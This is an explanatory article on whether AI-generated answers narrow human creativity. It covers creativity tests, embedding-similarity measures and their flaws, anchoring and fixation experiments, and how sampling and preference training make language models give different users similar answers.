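# Whether AI-Generated Answers Narrow Human Creativity

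## Creative search and how its narrowing is measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text. Developers train them on vast amounts of human writing by having them predict what comes next, then train them further to respond usefully to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Someone who needs a name for a café or a plot for a short story can type a request and get a reply within seconds. Researchers are studying whether getting ideas this way narrows human creativity. People who do so might consider fewer possibilities, end up with much the same ideas as each other, or get worse at thinking of ideas alone.

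Much depends on whether the model returns a direct answer or helps the person find one. A direct answer is a finished idea, solution or draft, such as a name for a café or a whole plot. The same model can instead return a question, a hint or a strategy for finding ideas. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at the University of Toronto in which some participants saw seven ready-made uses for a household object and others saw seven strategies for thinking of uses. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since "Try using it as a container" is phrased as a strategy but comes close to supplying an idea.

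### Creativity as a search

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. Boden argues that much of creativity consists of exploring a "conceptual space", a structured style of thinking such as the limerick or a branch of chemistry. A space can contain many thoughts that nobody has had yet. People will never run out of limericks, for example, although players exhausted noughts and crosses long ago. Boden compares this exploration to driving with a road map, where a driver who keeps to the motorway may never notice the side road to a pretty village, even though it is on the map.

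The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, refined this picture by separating three things that Boden had left together: the rules that define what belongs to the space (such as what makes something a limerick), the strategy for moving through it, and the standards for judging the results. Two composers can therefore work in the same style but find quite different pieces because their strategies differ, and some pieces may be unreachable with a given strategy.

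Creative search is the process by which a person moves through possible ideas, generating some and never reaching others. It narrows when the person stops reaching some ideas that are still possible. A direct answer can change where the person starts searching, or it can replace the search so that the person only judges the ideas they are given.

"New" also has two meanings. Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for "psychological") if it is new to the person who comes up with it, and H-creative if it is new to history. She imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it four centuries earlier. If an adult had mentioned one or more of the key ideas while talking with the girl, however, one might reasonably withhold the credit. Boden wrote this long before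 chatbots, but it applies to them too. Someone who copies a line from a chatbot has met an idea that is new to them without coming up with it. If ten thousand people each receive that line, it may be new to all of them, but it is still only one idea in history.

Experiments seldom measure either of Boden's two kinds of novelty directly. They can usually measure how one participant's ideas compare with those of the other participants, perhaps a few hundred people. This kind of novelty falls somewhere between Boden's two. Wiggins allows for it by noting that novelty depends on context, and that an idea can be new in one society and old in another.

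### The two standard tests

Psychologists distinguish divergent thinking, producing many different ideas in response to an open prompt, from convergent thinking, finding the only or best answer that fits given constraints. Most creative work needs both, as when a novelist thinks of a dozen endings and then chooses the one that fits the book.

The usual test of divergent thinking is the Alternate Uses Test. The experimenter names a common object and participants have a minute or two to list uses for it other than the normal one. For a shoe, someone might list flowerpot, pencil holder, piggy bank, hammer and doorstop. A list like this gets three scores.

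Fluency is the number of usable ideas, here five. Flexibility is the number of different categories those ideas fall into. The first three are all containers, the hammer is a tool and the doorstop is a weight, so flexibility is three. A person who listed five containers would also have a fluency of five, but a flexibility of one. (Kumar and colleagues use "creative flexibility" differently, to mean the distance between a person's later ideas and their earlier ones.) When people can see a list of AI ideas on the screen, their fluency score partly measures how much they copied.

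Originality, meaning how unusual the ideas are, is the hardest to measure reliably. In *Assessing creativity independently of language*, Becker and Cabeza (2022) used a traditional method based on rarity, which gave a use one point if it made up only 5% of all responses in the sample, two points if it made up only 1%, and none if it was more common. They gave 70 people a newspaper, a brick and a shoe, and checked whether each person's scores were consistent across the three objects. On a reliability scale where 1 would be perfect, fluency reached 0.77, flexibility 0.56 and originality only 0.38, so a person's originality score for one object is evidently a poor guide to their score for another.

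Many researchers now use a language model for scoring. Kumar and colleagues used one that other researchers had trained on human ratings from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.81 with human judgements. A review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, sets 0.70 as a rough minimum correlation for automated scores in research on groups, and finds no adequate support for using them to assess individuals.

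The choice of scoring method matters more than usual when AI is involved, because an idea's rarity depends on what other people in the sample wrote. Suppose everyone in a group copies the same clever AI suggestion. The rarity method gives the suggestion no points because it is now common, but an automated rater that scores each idea separately still gives it a high mark. The same answers could then support the conclusion that AI raised originality or that AI lowered it.

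The standard measure of convergent thinking is the Remote Associates Test, which the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick developed around 1960. Participants see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, the answer is *book*, which makes bookshelf, logbook and bookworm. Becker and Cabeza give a harder example, *fox*, *man* and *peep*, for which the answer is *hole*. The score is the number of correct answers.

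The two tests overlap only partly. In Becker and Cabeza's sample, people who solved more of the word problems also tended to list more uses, in more categories, for the everyday objects. Their uses did not score as more original, but the originality score had a reliability of only 0.38 and may have been too noisy to show a link. A more basic difference is that problems on the Remote Associates Test have correct answers, so people are expected to agree on answers such as *book*. The test can therefore show whether someone gets better or worse at finding answers, but not whether AI makes people's ideas more alike.

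### Putting a number on similarity

Counting categories by hand is slow, and it works badly for stories and essays. Most studies use embedding similarity instead. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and ideally gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

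cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of each number in A times the number in the same position in B. The bottom is the length of A times the length of B, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

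Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If using a shoe as a flowerpot has the vector A = (3, 4) and using it as a pencil holder has B = (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the two ideas count as nearly the same. A third idea, using the shoe as a hammer, has C = (4, −3). Its cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0 with the flowerpot and (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 with the pencil holder. The average over the three pairs is about 0.41. Some studies report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so that a bigger number means more variety.

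If one person wrote all three ideas, the average measures individual diversity, or how much one person's ideas differ from each other. If three people wrote one each, it measures group diversity, or how much ideas differ between people. Homogenisation is a fall in group diversity. Jo and Raghavan (2026) measure it in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* by comparing each participant's text with every other text from the same experimental group and averaging the results.

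The measure doesn't account for quality, so five unrelated bad ideas will score as more diverse than five good ones on a related theme. It also doesn't separate meaning from style. Two stories with unrelated plots may score as similar because both have the same smooth AI prose, and one plot told in two very different voices may score as dissimilar. Jo and Raghavan note that no standard measure exists. They chose seven embedding models in advance, including some meant to pick up style more than content, and added four measures based on wording. A result that holds across several such measures is more convincing than any single score.

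A cosine similarity of 0.7 between two people's answers may mean little more than that they were answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that language models had written in response to a range of prompts. Pairs of responses to different prompts typically had a cosine of about 0.11. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief who steals hours, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs passed 0.8, a level that an earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. Scores from people who used AI are therefore best compared with scores from people who did the same task without it.

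Text length can also distort measures of similarity. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then their first 20, and so on up to 150. Under one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 as the excerpts got longer, although the writers and topics stayed the same. It hardly changed under a different model built for comparing sentences. On a technical question-and-answer site, answers grew from 95 to 110 words on average after ChatGPT's release, and similarity under the first model also jumped. The jump remained when Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length.

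This weakens studies that track a website over the years more than experiments that randomly assign people to AI or no AI. Liu and Shu also reanalysed a well-known experiment on AI-assisted short stories by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. It had found that stories were more alike when their writers had seen an AI idea, and this held under all three embedding models Liu and Shu tried. But when they applied a common correction, subtracting the average vector and rescaling what remained, the AI-assisted stories looked more varied. They attribute this reversal to the correction, which inflates small differences among texts close to the average.

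Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that for some simple models, cosine similarity can take arbitrary values depending on technical choices in training. Embedding similarity can still be useful, but a single score from a single model deserves some suspicion.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"AI narrows creativity" can mean that a person explores less while using AI. Researchers test this by comparing the range of ideas a person produces with and without AI, using measures such as flexibility or individual diversity. The finished list of ideas leaves out any the person considered and dropped. Jo and Raghavan captured somewhat more of the search by saving participants' drafts every five seconds.

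Narrowing can also mean that different people produce more similar work. Participants can't detect this from their own work alone, so researchers have to compare work from different people.

Narrowing can also mean that a person does worse once the AI is gone. Unassisted creativity is performance on a task without AI, and a carry-over effect is any effect of earlier AI use on that later performance. Detecting one requires a second task after the help has stopped and a comparison group that worked without AI from the start. Kumar and colleagues used both standard tests in this way. Measuring how varied people's ideas are while they use AI is not enough to show what happens afterwards.

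The first two claims concern individual thinkers and groups, and one can be true without the other, as a made-up example shows. Four people list uses for a shoe. In one version they work alone, and in the other they all have the same AI list in front of them.

| | Categories when working alone | Categories with the same AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | container, tool | container, tool, toy, decoration |
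| Omar | musical instrument, weapon | container, tool, toy, decoration |
| Lena | toy, decoration | container, tool, toy, decoration |
| Piet | animal shelter, fuel | container, tool, toy, decoration |
| Each person covers | 2 | 4 |
| The group covers | 8 | 4 |

Each person's breadth doubles, but the group's coverage halves. Judging by what they wrote down, all four people could truthfully say that the AI had broadened their thinking. But no one now lists musical instruments, weapons, animal shelters or fuel, and no one in the group can tell that these ideas are missing. Ecologists make a similar distinction between the variety of species at one site and the variety across a whole region. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow those scales to separate the variety within one language model from the variety across many.

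The group's total also doesn't determine how many categories each person covered. If each of the four people had stuck to a different category, the group would still have covered four, but each person would have covered only a quarter as many as in the AI case.

The halving depends on people dropping their own ideas in favour of the list. If they instead keep their own and add the AI's, Ruth and Lena each cover four categories, Omar and Piet each cover six, and the group still covers all eight. But any two of them now share four categories, where before they shared none. Comparing people in pairs would therefore show homogenisation, while counting the group's categories would show no loss. So adoption, the share of AI-supplied ideas that a person keeps, matters less on its own than whether those ideas replace the person's own.

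## How a supplied idea anchors the ideas that follow

Whether AI ideas add to a person's own or replace them depends partly on what the person thinks of next. Psychologists were studying this decades before chatbots existed, by giving people arbitrary numbers, sketches and lists of words. They found two effects, anchoring and fixation, that sound alike but affect people's work differently.

### Anchoring and fixation

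Anchoring is the influence of a first value or idea on the judgements and ideas that follow it. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they watched a wheel of fortune spin to give a number between 0 and 100, and said whether the true figure was higher or lower. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

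Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust it too little. The starting number can also be one that people produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order had much smaller results after the first few steps, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

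Fixation happens when people reuse features of an example they have seen, which keeps them from exploring alternatives. David Jansson and Steven Smith brought the idea into design research in 1991, calling it "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes their experiments. Student designers worked alone on problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some also got a picture of an existing solution with deliberately chosen flaws, such as features that contradicted the brief. Designers who saw the picture tended to repeat its features, even when told to avoid particular ones. They drew about as many designs as the others, so counting ideas would have missed the effect.

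People can also copy an example's omissions. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993), designers who had seen an example measuring cup without an overflow device tended to leave the device out too.

A designer who copies a bad coffee cup may have trouble thinking of another way to stop spills. Smith and colleagues therefore chose tasks with no practical problem to solve. They asked 94 psychology students to invent creatures for an uninhabited planet and, in a separate task, new toys. Each task lasted 20 minutes. Before each one, 50 of the students spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, which the experimenters then took away. All three example creatures had four legs, antennae and a tail. Students who had seen them put tails on 37% of their own creatures, compared with 15% among students who had seen no examples, and antennae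 on 17%, compared with 5%. The difference for four legs could have been due to chance. Students in both groups drew about three creatures each. The toys showed a similar pattern, and in a second experiment a 23-minute gap between the examples and the task didn't significantly weaken the effect.

Smith and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 80 students in four groups of 20, to check whether students imitated the examples because they thought they were supposed to. The conformity score was the average share of a student's creatures that had each of the three features. It was 16% for students who saw no examples and 25% for those who saw examples with the usual instructions. A third group, warned that such examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas as different from them as possible, scored 33%. The fourth group, told that the examples were some of the best ideas so far and that similar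 ones would be preferable, scored 44%. The warning didn't reduce conformity, and the difference between 25% and 33% could be chance. Ward, Patterson and colleagues list other cases in which people copied from examples despite instructions not to, including experiments on inventing carpets.

These scores measure reuse more directly than they measure lost alternatives. A tail counts the same on a near copy of an example as on an otherwise very strange animal. The scores also can't show how many kinds of creature a student considered. In a follow-up experiment, however, Jansson and Smith found that designers who had seen an example produced less flexible and less original work.

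Someone selling a painting who asks an AI for a price, reads "£200" and settles on £230 may be anchored, meaning that the number has moved their estimate along a scale. Someone who asks for a café name, reads "Bean There" and then thinks of six more coffee puns is showing fixation, meaning that a feature of the example has carried over into their own ideas. Café names don't fall on a scale, and none is the correct answer. Anchoring is usually explained by people adjusting too little from the first number (Tversky and Kahneman), and fixation by the way memory works (Smith and colleagues).

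### Searching memory with cues

In 2006, the social psychologists Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe described that memory process in detail. They treat idea generation as a repeated search of associative memory, in which related pieces of knowledge are linked. Each search begins with a cue, such as a word from the task or an idea the person has just had. The cue activates a cluster of related knowledge, and the person forms ideas by combining parts of the cluster or applying it to the problem. These ideas tend to come quickly and resemble each other. When the cluster yields no more ideas, the person needs a new cue, which may lead to a different cluster or back to the same one. They give up after enough failed searches.

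A person listing uses for a shoe in the Alternate Uses Test might notice that it is hollow, think of containers, and write down flowerpot, pencil holder and piggy bank. When they run out of hollow objects, they might notice the hard heel and think of a hammer. Flexibility rises only when they move to a new cluster of ideas, as they do with the hammer. People usually list common uses before unusual ones, as one would expect if they begin with their strongest associations.

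An idea from an AI enters this process as a cue that the person didn't have to find. It can block other clusters by keeping its own active. Psychologists have seen a similar effect when people try to recall a list of words they have learned. Giving them some of the words as hints makes them recall fewer of the rest. A common explanation, which Smith and colleagues adopt, is that the supplied words compete with the missing ones. The same thing can happen on the Remote Associates Test, where people look for a word that links three others, such as *tree* for *apple*, *house* and *family*. People who had recently studied the pairs apple-pie, house-warming and family-secret did worse at such problems.

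Smith and colleagues argue by analogy, since they didn't measure memory competition in the students who drew creatures. A later version of the creature task gives some support to the idea of clusters. When the examples' features suggested hostility, people gave their own creatures hostile features that none of the examples had, so they had evidently picked up a theme as well as individual features.

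A supplied idea can also lead a person to a cluster of ideas they would have missed. Most people listing uses for a shoe will think of containers without help, so suggesting "flowerpot" adds little. Suggesting "burn it to keep warm" might get them thinking about the shoe's materials, and they could then think of cutting up the leather for patches or shredding the sole to cushion a playground.

A supplied list can also change how people divide their time. Suppose someone has six minutes and normally spends two on each cluster, reaching three. After seeing an AI list of ten containers, they might spend four minutes on containers and have time for only one other cluster. A list with one idea from each of five clusters would cover more clusters than they could have reached alone, but they might not explore any of them very far.

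This account can explain almost any result afterwards, which is its weakness. Researchers can say that an example blocked a cluster of ideas if it hurt, or opened one if it helped. To predict which will happen, they need to know what people would have thought of without the example.

### When examples help

Common examples can restrict creativity, while unusual ones can raise it above the level people reach without an example. The evidence includes a 2015 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by Ut Na Sio, Kenneth Kotovsky and Jonathan Cagan of how examples affect designers. This pattern fits the memory account, since an unusual example is more likely to come from a cluster of ideas the person wouldn't have reached alone. Whether AI ideas cause fixation therefore depends partly on how common those ideas are. A chatbot that offers everyone the most obvious uses for a shoe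 should do more harm than one that offers strange ones, and language models often give different people similar suggestions.

Reusing part of an example isn't always a failure. Crilly and Cardoso ask whether fixation is always bad and propose a definition that leaves the question open: a restricted exploration of the possible designs because of an unconscious bias from earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions. Under this definition, a designer who knowingly keeps a good hinge from an earlier product isn't fixated, and neither is someone who compares an AI's café name with five of their own and picks the AI's. But researchers can't tell a deliberate choice from an unconscious one by counting features in finished work. They would have to ask people or, like Jansson and Smith, use examples with features that nobody would have a good reason to keep.

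### AI images, web search and human partners

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, applied the methods of fixation research to an AI tool. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Everyone first saw an example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers planned to look for in the sketches. Twenty people then worked with no aid, 20 could use Google Image Search and 20 could use Midjourney, which generates pictures from written prompts. Because the researchers, not Midjourney, supplied the example, the experiment mainly tests whether an image generator helps people move away from an idea they have already seen.

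Sketches from the Midjourney group shared more features with the robot than sketches from the group with no aid, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. But image search had almost the same effect. On the scale of the statistical model, the increase over no aid was 0.32 for Midjourney and 0.27 for image search. By these estimates, a typical sketch had roughly 35% of the robot's features with Midjourney, 33% with image search and 24% with no aid. The difference between the two tools is about a quarter of one feature, which is far too little to show that AI images fixate people more than images found through search.

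The abstract also reports that people who used AI produced fewer ideas, with less variety and lower originality, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The range of plausible effects includes zero for both the number and the variety of sketches, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues themselves call the effects on originality negligible. Image search reduced the number of sketches more clearly than Midjourney did. Both tools took time away from drawing, and after adjusting for this, the estimated effect of Midjourney on the number of sketches was close to zero.

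The prompts suggest why the AI didn't help people move away from the example robot. Of the 117 prompts participants wrote, about 44% contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Of the 468 images Midjourney produced, 44% showed humanoid robots that resembled the example. One participant described the next step: "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it". On the memory account, people turned the cue they already had into a prompt and got back more material from the same cluster.

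Sketches also tended to have more of the robot's features when the images just before them did, with a correlation of 0.56. This doesn't prove that the images influenced the sketches, because someone thinking about robots will probably both ask for images of robots and draw them.

Some participants moved away from the robot but then stuck closely to what Midjourney gave them, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call "fixation displacement". One participant typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces closely based on the images on the screen. These sketches scored low on fixation because they shared few features with the robot. This may be the experiment's most relevant observation about what AI answers do to people, and the main measure doesn't capture it. But it rests on a reading of individual cases, and other cases look better. Another participant began with prompts such as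 "dragon", moved on to a robot based on Einstein, dropped that as well and ended with an abstract design.

Most participants were novices using a 2023 version of Midjourney. More experienced users might write better prompts, and a newer tool could produce pictures faster, which would leave more time for drawing.

Web search may also anchor a team's ideas. PsyPost's *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate* describes a study in which researchers compare the internet to a giant set of examples that guides people towards solutions others have already thought of. They add that an individual may still benefit from searching.

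In 2011, Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith studied groups brainstorming about matters such as how to improve a campus, and found that seeing other members' ideas impaired people's production of ideas. The memory account predicts this, since a cue activates the same cluster whether it came from a colleague or a computer.

A colleague who missed the first idea may supply different cues. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues imagine a team planning green transport for a city. Someone suggests electric buses, and the team spends an hour on variations, all with electric motors. Then an intern who arrived late asks whether they have considered bicycles. The intern was more likely than the others to think of bicycles because they had missed that hour.

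Direct comparisons between AI and human partners exist, but they don't necessarily measure fixation. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* covers an experiment led by Min Tang with 202 university students in Germany, who worked with another student, with Google or with ChatGPT. According to the headline, humans kept an advantage on one creative task. But one partner can lead to more creative results than another for many reasons, such as better ideas or more motivation. To find out whether the source itself matters, researchers could show everyone the same ideas and tell half that a person wrote them and the other half that an AI did.

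### Reading a list in order to avoid it

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for 20 plots so that she can rule them all out. She doesn't intentionally reuse any part of them, but if any exposure to ideas causes fixation, reading them has made it harder for her to think of a different plot.

Researchers tested something very similar with 144 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago, who had three minutes to think of unusual uses for a car tyre. Half of the students could see five common uses on the screen the whole time, such as a tyre swing and a flower planter. The researchers told half of this group to avoid those five uses and presented the uses to the rest simply as examples. They also told half of the students without a list to avoid ideas that many others would think of.

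The students who were given the list and told to avoid it came up with the most original ideas. They also covered more categories, an average of 3.9 compared with 3.2 across the other groups, even though the researchers left the five listed uses out of the count. Neither the list nor the general instruction reliably helped on its own. Knowing exactly which uses were common seems to have helped, but only when students were told to avoid them.

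When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs instead of words, the benefit mostly disappeared. Students who saw the photographs as plain examples had fewer original ideas than students who saw nothing. Telling students to avoid the pictured uses removed this disadvantage, but those students didn't clearly do better than the other groups. Asking an image generator for things to avoid may therefore be riskier than asking for a written list.

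These results are hard to reconcile with the students who kept drawing tails after being told to be as different as possible. The reason may be partly that people can easily check an idea against a list of whole uses, such as "tyre swing". The students in the creature experiment would first have had to notice that all three examples had tails, because the warning named no features. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg (2005) found that instructions to avoid specific flaws did work. Their participants saw flawed designs, such as a disposable cup that spilled when squeezed, and those who had the instructions copied no more than people who had seen no example. But Jansson and Smith had also named features to avoid, and their designers repeated them anyway, so naming specific features probably helps but doesn't always prevent copying.

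The novelist isn't fixated if she moves past the listed plots to others she wouldn't have found otherwise. The list still affects her search because she avoids the plots on it, which helps only if those plots are obvious. The five uses for a tyre were ones that students from the same university had often thought of themselves, but a chatbot's 20 plots may include some that few other novelists would think of. She might also rule out more than the list contains. If one of the plots is a dull story about a lighthouse keeper, she may avoid lighthouses altogether and miss a good lighthouse story she would have thought of later.

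## Why language models give different people similar answers

People who send a chatbot the same request often get similar answers. The chatbot generates each answer afresh, with an element of chance, so the answers can differ, but some are far more likely than others. If a chatbot gave every novelist a different list of plots, each novelist might fixate on something, but the lists wouldn't push them all towards the same book.

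### Drawing an answer at random

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Time is a", the probabilities might be 60% for "river", 10% for "thief" and almost 0% for "sandwich". The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so every request has a probability distribution over possible answers.

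If a hundred people send the same request for a metaphor for time to the same model, their answers all come from one probability distribution, whereas people who think of their own metaphors draw on different experiences. The more the probability is concentrated on a few answers, the more often people will get the same one.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* reports that a higher temperature allows more creative text but may make it less coherent. The extra randomness affects every token, including those where only one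 or two words would make sense. A higher temperature may not add much variety either. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that models still gave similar answers to open-ended requests at high temperatures. They attributed this partly to the hidden markers that chatbots use to separate the user's words from the model's.

### How preference training concentrates the odds

Developers start with a base model, which they have trained only to continue text. They then show it example requests with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning, and usually go on to train it on human preferences. In the classic version of preference training, raters compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model to maximise

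average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model's distribution before this stage and π is the distribution after it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The new probability of each answer y to a request x is its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, it becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

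That is useful if one answer is right and the other is wrong, but less useful for café names, where a small difference in reward may mean very little. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. They found that reward models' scores correlated less strongly with people's average ratings when the answers were similar in quality. Training on such rewards could therefore favour one answer even when people on the whole had no preference. But correlations tend to fall when the range of scores is narrower, so the drop may partly be a statistical effect.

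Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that even a perfect reward model would narrow the answers, because the raters themselves prefer typical text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's own probabilities as a measure of how typical an answer is. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

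r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Putting this into the earlier formula adds a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref to the power α/β. The result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves the original distribution raised to the power γ, and γ is above 1 if raters have any preference for typical text.

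Suppose a model has three equally good café names to offer, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3.

| | Original probability | Cubed | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Name B | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Name C | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.160 | 1.00 |

The chance that two users get the same name is the sum of the squared probabilities, which rises from 38% (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) before training to about 64% afterwards. Each user still gets a name as good as before, but the chance that none of ten users sees Name C rises from 11% to 60%.

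In this example, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the loss of variety, because it would take the cube root of each probability. In a real model, temperature acts on tokens rather than whole ideas, so the correction is less exact.

To test whether raters have this preference, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can differ in quality, and typical wording may be easier to follow, so some of this "bias" could be good judgement. The estimates also don't show how large γ is in practice, because they use the average probability per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer,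 and because β varies with how developers train each model.

### Oak, hammer, rose

The simplest way to measure similarity is to count identical answers, which requires no embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked language models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In 28 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

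"Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text, but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables in the models' answers, so the models weren't just giving the most common words.

People also have favourite answers. Around 2004, psychologists asked American undergraduates to list members of various categories. In the 20 categories that overlap with the census, the most popular answer made up an average of 36% of the students' first responses, compared with 69% of the models' responses. Only 31% of the students began their list of trees with oak. For fruit, 14% of them put orange first, but the models gave it only 3 times in 828. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were starting a list and the models were giving a single answer. People who live in the same country can also be more alike than the models. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, which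 the models named only twice in 820 answers.

Answers were often similar even when models avoided the most obvious one. When a model didn't name ketchup as a condiment, it named mustard 91% of the time. In the July version, asking for an *unusual* fruit raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian.

A model can also differ from other models without giving its own users varied answers. Claude Fable 5 scored as more unusual than many other models, partly because it answered "gouda" when asked to name a cheese. But it gave that answer all eight times, so two of its users would probably both get gouda. For one-word answers like these, switching models might add more variety than asking Fable 5 again.

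### Chatbots and people on creativity tests

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three tests of divergent thinking. In the Alternate Uses Test, participants listed uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. In Forward Flow, they started with a word such as "candle" and kept writing the next word that came to mind. In the third test, they listed ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. PNAS Nexus published a later version of the study in March 2026.

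For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept seven models, each from a different developer. They then calculated the average cosine distance between participants' answers. A larger distance means the answers are more varied.

| Test | Distance between people | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Forward Flow | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.82 | 0.67 |

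The models scored about as well as people for individual originality: slightly higher on two of the tests and lower on Forward Flow.

These gaps don't seem to come from differences in text length, which can distort embeddings. People and models were asked for the same number of unrelated words, and the models' lists were still more alike. On the Alternate Uses Test, the gap remained when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, with an average distance of 0.85 between people's answers and 0.71 between models' answers. They also compared their results with human answers from before chatbots were common, in case some of their online participants had secretly used AI.

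Using models from different companies added almost no variety. The average distance between answers was 0.445 for unrelated models and 0.441 for five versions of Meta's Llama. Changing the instructions helped somewhat more. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as bold and original as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, which raised the distance on the Alternate Uses Test from 0.46 to 0.58. Telling them to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised it, to 0.49. People's answers still varied much more, with a distance of 0.74.

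Longer texts show a similar pattern. Moon, Green and Kushlev compared 2,200 college admissions essays by people and by GPT models. As Wenger and Kenett report, the models' essays were more alike and contributed fewer new ideas. Admissions essays are a hard test for a model, though, because applicants write about their own lives, and a model has no personal details to draw on unless someone supplies them.

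Web search results are also a useful comparison, because many people who don't ask a chatbot would search the web instead. Parikh reports that Wright and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen tested 27 models and found that all of them gave less diverse information than a web search. The study is more about what people learn than what they invent, but writers and designers often start by looking things up.

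### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

The best-known evidence on open-ended requests comes from Jiang and colleagues, who collected 26,000 real ones, 58% of which asked for creative content (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). They tested more than 70 models. For 79% of the requests they analysed, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. In their most famous example, they asked 25 models for 50 metaphors each about time and reported two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

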